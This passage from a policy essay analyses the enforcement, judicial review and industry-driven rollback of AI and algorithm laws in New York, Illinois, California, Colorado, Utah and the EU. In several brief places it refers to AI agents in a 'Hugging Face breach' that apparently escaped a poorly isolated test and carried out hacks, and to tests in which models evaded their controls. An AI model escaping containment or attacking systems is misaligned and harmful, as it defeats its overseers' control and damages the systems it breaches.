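Most of the others may not have broken the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and references 30 percent each, is covered. If it drops the references and gives the interview 60 percent, it is no longer covered, even though its use of the software hasn't changed. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said they were not. Outsiders therefore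 can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

The published audits look suspiciously good. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 often attracts attention in discrimination cases, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers might well advise this, because a bad result could support a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than a city fine.

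According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also leaves auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent the software from another company, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the underlying system.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. When the staff tested the city's telephone line for complaints,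 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned.

The department had taken its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had published an audit. So it was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that had published nothing faced little risk. According to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department received only two complaints about hiring software in two years.

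The maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A hypothetical $20,000 audit would cost less than the expected fine for a full year only if the chance of getting caught that year were above 3.7 percent. An employer that had published nothing could reasonably have thought the chance was much lower.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller thought the law allowed such proactive enforcement, but *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no such power.

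Enforcement may now be reviving. In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani put Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, in charge of the department. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). In September, Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. A policy statement that autumn warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms. The department's largest settlement under Levine, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring software. Still, an election and an appointment did more for Local Law 144 than its first two years of operation. The city council did not have to pass the law again, as it would have if it had repealed it in 2024.

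### A privacy law that individuals can enforce

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 depends much less on officials for enforcement. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprints or face scan. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Few people used the law at first, but lawyers began to bring class actions in 2015. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognised faces in photographs.

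Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. The first known case came in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, which settled two years later for $1.4 billion, more than any case in Illinois produced. A public official can be a formidable enforcer, but the Texas law did almost nothing for its first 13 years, and companies had good reason to ignore it until an attorney general chose to enforce it.

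Private lawsuits also create opposition to a law. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could violate the state's biometric privacy act every time it scanned the same worker's finger. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The next year, the legislature limited each person to one award. This greatly reduced companies' potential liability but kept the right to sue, so lawyers still have a reason to bring cases even if public interest in biometrics fades.

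This approach is hard to copy for frontier AI. A worker knows that her employer scanned her finger, and the violation affects her personally. When a developer skips a safety test, no specific person has lost anything yet, and the people who might be harmed later don't know who they are. A legislature could let any resident sue, but this would probably bring a flood of weak cases and a campaign to repeal the law. The developer's employees are more promising enforcers, since they know what happened.

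### The enforcement record of the frontier AI laws

No fines have been widely reported under California's SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The record is too short to call these laws dormant, but their design gives some idea of which are most likely to become so.

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, sets up no new AI regulator. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the act's $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act doesn't let the public sue over missing reports, but whistleblowers can sue if a company retaliates against them, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial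 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

After the duties began, the emergency office still hadn't released its official system for incident reports and was giving companies contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq also notes that the act doesn't define "discover", although the 15-day deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. The reports are confidential and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports it has received, if any.

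Whistleblowers, the state's best source of information, may be a weaker source than they seem. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the act protects, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who notices a problem outside her own job may therefore have less protection than the colleague responsible for assessing it.

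SB 53 avoids one of Local Law 144's main faults. Thousands of employers in New York might use hiring software, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and California officials could list most of them from the news. Anyone can check whether those companies have published the required safety framework, but it is much harder to check whether they follow it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still described California as deciding how to implement the law, and argued that those decisions would affect AI governance well beyond the state.

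New York put the RAISE Act's oversight office in a more specialised agency, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experienced examiners and is used to demanding documents from powerful companies. It also recovers much of its spending from the firms it supervises. If New York funds the AI office the same way, the office will depend less on tax revenue. But the department's examiners know more about balance sheets than about language models, and the office will have to compete with AI companies for people who understand both.

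The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so it doesn't have to wait for the public to notice one.

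The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research and innovation instead of enforcement. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. The Commission took two years (December 2023 to December 2025) to fine the social network X under its law on online platforms, so four months without a fine is weak evidence that it has lost interest in AI. It will be much more worrying if the Commission has opened no serious case by the end of 2028.

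### Whether new incidents renew attention

Downs allowed that interest could revive in the last stage of his cycle, and AI keeps producing events that could revive it. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), found a similar pattern in news coverage of shootings. Journalists publish a great many stories after a dramatic event, then move on unless new events hold their attention. Hayes added that they struggle to build a compelling story around consensus. Partisan disputes over AI may therefore help keep it in the news, even as they make a law harder to pass.

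An issue can return to the news many times before the coverage changes a law. Hayes wrote after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months after the shooting, the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers, and Congress did not pass a significant gun law until 2022, after another school massacre.

The Hugging Face breach got a faster response, but mostly in the form of new proposals. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the omission a mistake. In November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Governor Newsom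 leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to them.

This is roughly what one would expect from Peters and Hogwood: a second burst of attention goes into revising the first response. The revision may help safety in the long run, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the reports SB 53 already requires. Legislators get more credit for a new bill than for asking how many engineers an emergency office employs.

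### Whether an idle agency would notice a missed date

An uneventful 2027 can hardly reduce enforcement by an agency that has never opened a case. New York City's department neglected Local Law 144 because of a lack of money, a narrow definition and a broken complaint line, even though nobody had refuted the concern about biased hiring software. Justifying a law by what AI can already do therefore gives it little protection against nonenforcement, although it gives a later official like Levine a reason to revive the law.

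A missed AGI date could do more harm to an agency that is still being built, as Illinois's audit system will be in January 2028. The office created by New York's RAISE Act will be a year old that month, when the governor proposes the annual budget. If a budget official cut the office's request for more model testers without mentioning AGI, it would be almost impossible to prove that the missed date influenced the decision, because the public record would show only unfilled positions.

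## What courts do when the facts behind a law change

A judge who strikes down a law must give reasons, and the company that sued can present evidence, whereas a government can cut an office's budget without explaining why. In 2028, a developer could argue in court that the legislature passed an audit law because it expected AGI soon, that AGI has not arrived, and that the law is therefore no longer valid.

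American courts have occasionally accepted the argument that a law should no longer stand because the facts behind it have changed. Its success depends mainly on how closely the court examines the legislature's reasons, and courts examine them much more closely when a law requires a company to speak.

### What findings do

Findings mainly help judges interpret the rest of a statute. If a word in the operative text is ambiguous, a judge may prefer the meaning that fits the stated purpose. Findings can also help show that a legislature had the power to act, as when Congress explains how an activity affects trade between states. They don't impose duties that a company could violate.

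Legislative findings rarely bind courts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921) that courts need not treat a legislature's declaration of facts as conclusive. A court can reject a finding, but it can also uphold a law whose findings are partly wrong. In 2007, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion even though it considered some of Congress's findings incorrect, including a claim that no medical school taught the method.

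### Laws that can expire with their facts

*Block v. Hirsh* concerned rent control in Washington, D.C., where rents had soared as people moved to the city during the First World War. In 1919, Congress set up a commission to fix fair rents for two years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as a temporary measure and said the same rules might not be justified permanently. Congress then extended the law twice, and in May 1922 it declared the emergency still existed.

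That August, the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment building. The new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over, and the lower courts dismissed the case without hearing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Holmes, again writing for the Court, said judges should respect a legislature's account of present facts but could not ignore an obvious mistake. He called Congress's declaration "no more than prophecy" to the extent that it concerned the future. A law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, even if nobody repeals it.

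Holmes noted that the government now employed fewer people in Washington and builders had put up more homes. He wrote that if the only question were whether the law was still in force in April 1924, the Court would have to say no. But the rent order dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for evidence about conditions that year.

Eleven years later, the Court applied the same idea to a permanent law. Tennessee required railways to pay half the cost whenever the state separated a highway from a railway line, and it ordered one company to build a $17,400 underpass in Lexington. In *Nashville, Chattanooga & St. Louis Railway v. Walters* (1935), the company argued that cars had changed the facts behind this rule. It said the new road would carry fast through traffic that competed with the railway, and that cars would be a greater danger than trains. Tennessee's highest court had refused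 to consider these arguments. The Supreme Court held that a statute valid when enacted may become invalid when conditions change. It told the state court to consider the evidence, but did not decide that the railway should pay nothing.

If an audit law would be constitutional without AGI on the way, AGI's failure to arrive doesn't make it unconstitutional. Both cases might seem to help a developer challenge such a law if 2027 passes without AGI, but the law in *Chastleton* was valid only during an emergency because judges at the time thought the Constitution allowed rent control only as a temporary response to one. Later courts dropped that requirement, and California's highest court held in 1976 that a city could control rents without an emergency. States have never needed an emergency to make companies hire auditors.

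The argument would be stronger against an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which would allow such an order only if there were a present or impending catastrophic risk. If the risk had passed, the company could argue that the order no longer met the act's conditions.

### Why a wrong finding seldom brings down a law

In 1923, Congress banned shipping "filled milk" across state lines. Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the milk fat. Congress declared in the statute that the product was injurious to health and a fraud on the public. A company charged with shipping a brand called Milnut objected that this declaration stopped it from defending itself.

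*United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) upheld the ban. The Court said it would have presumed that supporting facts existed even if Congress had written no findings, so including them did not harm the company. Citing *Chastleton*, it agreed that a company could challenge a law by showing that the facts the law depended on had ceased to exist. But a judge could ask only whether any known or reasonably assumed facts supported it. Courts now apply this test, called rational-basis review, to most economic regulation.

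The company later added vitamins to its product, which weakened the claim that filled milk was unhealthy. In 1944, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its conviction for shipping the improved version, because shoppers could still mistake it for real milk. This fraud argument failed in 1972, when a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the government had no rational basis for singling out Milnut's successor, Milnot, since companies could lawfully ship other imitation milks that closely resembled it. The changed-facts argument succeeded only after both justifications for the act had failed, 49 years after Congress passed it.

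The test is easy for governments to pass. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co* (1981), dairies and plastics companies challenged a state ban on throwaway plastic milk jugs. Minnesota's legislature had found that throwaway containers wasted energy and filled landfills, but it still allowed paper cartons. The companies produced impressive evidence that shoppers would switch to cartons and that the ban would make both problems worse. The trial judge believed them, and the state's highest court struck down the ban.

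The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said a state does not have to convince judges that its legislature was right, as long as the question is "at least debatable". One of Minnesota's arguments was a forecast. A state senator had said that once companies invested in plastic jugs, the jugs would be very hard to get rid of, so the state should act before they spread. The state court had dismissed this as speculative, but the Supreme Court thought a legislature could rationally believe it. Supporters of early AI rules make much the same argument for regulating AI while it is still spreading.

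*Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993) concerned a rule that exempted some small television systems from local franchising. The Supreme Court held that it did not matter whether Congress had actually acted for the reason offered in court, and that a law could rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for the law, so a developer who proved that AGI had not arrived would still have to rule out all the others.

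### Why the Voting Rights Act fared worse

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision because the facts behind it were out of date. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made certain states and counties, mostly in the South, get federal approval before they changed their voting rules. Congress chose them by a formula, which covered places that had used literacy tests or similar barriers and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in 1964. Congress later added data from 1968 and 1972.

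In 2006, Congress renewed the requirement for 25 years without updating the formula. The Senate vote was 98–0. By then, the share of black adults registered to vote in Mississippi had risen from under 7 percent to 76 percent, slightly above the white share. Five justices held that Congress could not use 40-year-old data to justify a current burden. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the approval requirement was one reason the figures had improved. She compared abandoning it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are still dry.

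Justice Ginsburg's argument would probably have been enough under rational-basis review because it was at least debatable. The majority demanded more because it saw federal approval of state laws as an extraordinary intrusion, and because the formula treated some states differently from others. A developer could not easily use either point against an AI safety law, which regulates companies rather than states. *Shelby County* still shows the risk of renewing a law without looking at its data. The approval requirement remains law but applies almost nowhere, because Congress has not agreed on a new formula.

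### A finding that New York has to renew

Some legislatures require periodic checks of the facts behind a law. Under New York State's Emergency Tenant Protection Act of 1974, a city can regulate rents only during a housing emergency, and it can declare one only if no more than 5 percent of the rental homes it would cover are vacant. New York City surveys its housing about every three years, and the city council must then declare the emergency again for rent regulation to continue.

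New York City's vacancy rate was 4.54 percent in 2021, after many residents had left during the pandemic. The city has about 2.3 million rental homes, so roughly 10,000 more empty ones would have pushed the rate past the limit and put the rules for about a million apartments at risk. By 2023, the rate had fallen to 1.41 percent. The count can also be challenged in court. When the small city of Kingston declared an emergency in 2022, landlords sued over how it had measured vacancies, and the state's highest court did not rule against them until 2025.

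A state could copy this for AI and let audit requirements lapse unless officials found, every three years, that the danger persisted. Supporters could then always point to a recent finding to justify the law. But this would work like a sunset clause, and it would need something to measure. AGI has no equivalent of a vacancy rate. Officials could count serious incidents instead, but then the audits would lapse if they succeeded in preventing incidents.

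### When a law makes a company speak

In a footnote to *Carolene Products*, the Court suggested that it might be less ready to presume a law constitutional if the law appeared to violate a specific constitutional right. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. As LawAI points out, it therefore applies to AI transparency laws, which make companies publish information about their products.

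The first major test involves California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) treats the complaint as a preview of future constitutional arguments. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026 (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

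In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. According to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), he ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. He said the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. Lawfare reports that he examined the law more closely than courts traditionally do with disclosure rules. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

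Much of the dispute is about which of these tests applies:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The government must have a compelling interest and must restrict speech no more than it needs to. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny.** The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without reaching much further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising. If a company has to disclose only factual, uncontroversial information about its goods or services, the rule must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

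A July brief in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues for applying *Zauderer*. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the court that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest", which is close to the wording of the intermediate scrutiny test. The state is probably preparing to defend the law under either test.

Two courts have disagreed about nearly identical laws in California and New York that required social media platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California was making companies express opinions on controversial subjects, applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. In August 2026, a federal judge in New York called the same kind of report "purely factual and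 uncontroversial" and upheld that state's law under *Zauderer*. Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York's Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026) argues that the conflict makes Supreme Court review more likely.

The line between fact and opinion could be hard to draw for frontier AI. A statement that an outside auditor tested a model in May is factual. A developer's explanation of how it decides which risks are catastrophic looks more like the opinions in *X Corp.*, and California's law requires developers to include something close to that explanation in their safety frameworks.

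Laws that dictate what companies must say are even more vulnerable in court. In February 2026, a federal court blocked a Texas law that required a warning on foods containing any of 44 ingredients. The warning said that other jurisdictions did not recommend the ingredient for human consumption, but some of them allowed many of the ingredients, according to Mondaq's *Consumer-Packaged Goods Companies Gain Ground Against State Labeling Mandates*. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) objects to California's required warnings on social media because he thinks they make platforms express a subjective government opinion. A state that forced developers to warn their users that AGI was near would face the same objection, and the warning would be outdated once the predicted date had passed.

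### How much proof a forecast needs

Courts can accept forecasts even under heightened review. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1978 that a federal agency limiting joint ownership of newspapers and broadcasters did not need complete factual support for its predictions. The Court showed Congress similar deference in two decisions called *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997). Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise fail. The rule affected speech without favouring any message, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a form of heightened review.

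In 1994, the justices said they owed substantial deference to Congress's predictions, but the government still had to show that the harm was real and not merely conjectural. They sent the case back, and the two sides spent 18 months gathering evidence. In 1997, the Court upheld the rule 5–4 because Congress had drawn reasonable conclusions from substantial evidence, without deciding whether its predictions were right.

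Under strict scrutiny, this deference largely disappears. California cited *Turner* to defend a ban on selling violent video games to children. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough.

Even the milder *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures requires some evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a California law made unlicensed pregnancy centres tell clients that they had no medical licence. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the notice failed even that test. A disclosure has to address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and California had not shown that women were confused about who was treating them. The notice was also burdensome, since a centre might have to print it in up to 13 languages in an advertisement.

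Companies cite *NIFLA* to challenge other disclosure rules, and it is probably the most useful precedent for a developer who wants to argue that AGI is hypothetical. But California offered almost no evidence in that case. A state with test results showing what frontier models can do would be in a much stronger position.

### One audit duty, three findings

Imagine that in late 2026 three states each passed the Model Audit Act, with an added duty to publish a summary of every audit. The acts differ only in their findings:

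- The first state found that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027.
- The second found that AGI may arrive at an unknown time and could cause a catastrophe.
- The third listed recorded incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

In 2029, most people agree that AGI has not arrived, and a developer sues all three states.

The duty to hire an auditor is ordinary economic regulation, so the court applies rational-basis review, and all three states should win. The first state's finding is false, but its lawyers can defend the audits on any other plausible ground, such as the hacking abilities of existing models, even if no legislator thought of it in 2026. The second state's finding is still true, though its lawyers hardly need it. The third state could win even if the incidents had stopped, because people could reasonably debate whether the audits helped to stop them.

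The published summary is compelled speech, so the findings matter more. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, a court considers only the interests the state actually puts forward. The first state would struggle to defend the requirement if its hearings dealt only with AGI in 2027. Its lawyers could cite *Turner* and argue that the prediction was reasonable at the time, but even the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues was much less certain than "will arrive". The developer could also argue that the state is still compelling speech in 2029 to address a danger it had expected two years earlier. If the legislature had also heard evidence about hacking, the state might win despite its finding.

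The second state gave no date, so an uneventful year can't prove it wrong. But the lack of a date may count against it in court, because a danger that could come at any time or never is easy to call purely hypothetical. The state would need evidence that the danger may come, such as tests in which models evaded their controls. California's SB 53 has similar conditional findings, though some also cite an expert report.

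The third state has the best case because the attack on Hugging Face actually happened. Its lawyers would still have to connect the incident to the remedy. If the agents escaped because of a badly isolated test, the state would have to show that an annual audit would have found the fault and that publishing a summary would have made the developer fix it. The developer might also argue that it repaired the fault in 2026, so the state is relying on old facts. Recent incident reports would be the best answer, which is one reason to require reporting and audits in the same law.

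If a court strikes down the summary requirement, the rest of the act may survive. Courts often remove an unconstitutional provision and leave the others in force, especially if the legislature has said it wants this. Developers in the first state would still have to commission audits and send the results to the attorney general, but the public would no longer see them.

### Precaution in European law

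EU courts apply the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before scientists have established how serious a risk is. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer, the only producer, objected that nobody had proved this, and the EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban.

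The court upheld the ban. It said that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, and could disagree with their advisers if they gave adequate scientific reasons. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk that no science supported. Before acting, they had to assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed.

The European rule resembles the one in *NIFLA*, but it covers restrictions on products as well as compelled speech. An American state could ban a product on rational speculation if the ban affected no protected right, whereas a European ban justified by precaution would need a scientific assessment. In the three-findings example, an unsupported prediction that AGI will arrive by 2027 would be a poor basis for precautionary measures even before 2028, while an undated warning supported by serious tests would come close to what the court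 accepted in *Pfizer*.

Precautionary measures must also be revised as the evidence changes. The virginiamycin ban required the European Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000. In a 2006 case on mad cow disease, the EU's highest court said that when new information changes the perception of a risk, the EU institutions must ensure the rules are adapted. A company can therefore argue in Europe too that the facts have changed, but new evidence may also justify stricter rules, as it did when the EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

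The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on how the law is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. If AGI has not arrived by then, the Commission will have to consider whether the rules on systemic risk still fit the evidence. Since those rules don't depend on AGI, it could conclude that they still fit without taking a position on when AGI will arrive.

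## Competition and industry pressure as causes of rollback

Governments began cutting back AI rules well before any of the best-known predicted dates for AGI had passed. Since January 2025, a US president has revoked the main federal policy on AI, Colorado has replaced its pioneering AI act before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed a large part of its AI Act. These rollbacks might suggest that AGI forecasts have little effect on whether a law survives.

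On this view, whether a law survives depends on who bears its costs and who is in office. Companies that would bear the costs lobby against it from the start. Officials listen because they fear losing investment to another state or a technological race to China, and officials who don't listen may be replaced at the next election. In 2028, a missed AGI date would give these companies one more argument, but they would have fought the law anyway. They would also fight a law about present harms, so advocates would gain little by no longer talking about AGI.

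If this is right, rollbacks should come just before a law's compliance costs begin or when a new party takes office, and the officials responsible should cite cost and competition. The record since 2025 can be used to test both predictions. It can't be used to measure how much more a missed AGI forecast would weaken these laws, because the forecast year has not begun.

### Biden's executive order

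On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked dozens of President Biden's orders, including the October 2023 order on AI, which imposed reporting duties on developers. Six months earlier, the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal the AI order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

The change of government is enough to explain the revocation. A missed AGI date can't explain it, since *AI 2027* had not yet come out. But a president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so this case is weak evidence of how easily a new government could undo a statute.

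### Colorado replaces its act before it begins

Colorado's 2024 act dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It would have required the software's developers and the businesses using it to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the software's effects every year.

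Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, disliked the act from the start. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and feared that a patchwork of state rules would deter competition. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut legislator on identical bills, but Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, leaving Colorado to act alone. A week after Polis signed, trade groups that said they represented "thousands of companies in Colorado" complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had ignored most of their concerns.

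In 2025, Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI act and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes. One official accused such laws of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on companies, and another said that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state's attorney general that paused enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

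Polis signed a replacement on 14 May that drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Businesses must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

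Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to extensive industry pushback as well as the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it can't have started the retreat, because Polis had asked for changes two years earlier and the replacement grew out of a working group he had convened the previous autumn. Power did not change hands either, since Democrats passed, delayed and replaced the act. Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The first version regulated software that employers and lenders already used, so a failed forecast doesn't explain the rollback.

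Even the weaker law may not take effect on time. Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets many requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, border control and policing. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Niestadt (2026) gives the official reasons in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Many countries had been late to choose the authorities that would enforce the rules, the technical standards were also delayed, and the Commission wanted to reduce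 the regulatory burden.

The Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

To Vima's *EU Delays High Risk AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback* attributes the delay to pressure from technology companies, although a Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". The official reasons have some merit, since a company can hardly prove that it meets unfinished standards. But industry pressure can add to the effect of late standards, because a government that wants to help companies will give more weight to any practical difficulty. The duties remain in the law, so the EU has so far postponed them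 rather than repealed them. Unfinished standards would be a less convincing reason for a second postponement in 2027.

The same package added a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), which suggests that European legislators still cared about present harms.

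### New York and Utah

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its strength before it became law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also agreed to create an oversight office, which the bill had lacked.

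Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. Opponents had objected to the bill's cost since the summer, and she addressed that complaint by copying a law that companies already had to obey. The timing allows other explanations. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week earlier. Opponents could also have used Kokotajlo's concession in November that events were running behind his scenario, though their objections to cost predated it.

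In Utah, the pressure came from the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed HB 286, which had thresholds like California's. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, with a separate child protection plan for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not become law. The Broadband Breakfast article reports that it died in the Senate, while Keith's account of a December debate, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

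The opposition fits the administration's general campaign against state AI laws. It can't have been simple partisanship, because the bill's author, the majority leader and the president were all Republicans. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Competition can also lead companies to retreat from voluntary commitments. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety rules for its own work, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone can lose customers and staff to rivals that continue, and its pause may not make anyone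 safer.

Dario Amodei had written a month earlier that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, so this was not a reaction to a missed forecast. The nearer powerful AI seems, the more a company stands to lose by pausing, as does a country that believes it is racing China. Belief in imminent AGI can therefore weaken safeguards while people still hold it, which counts against the claim that forecasts hardly matter. If AGI came to seem distant, opponents of regulation could call the earlier warnings a false alarm, but their argument about the race would lose some force.

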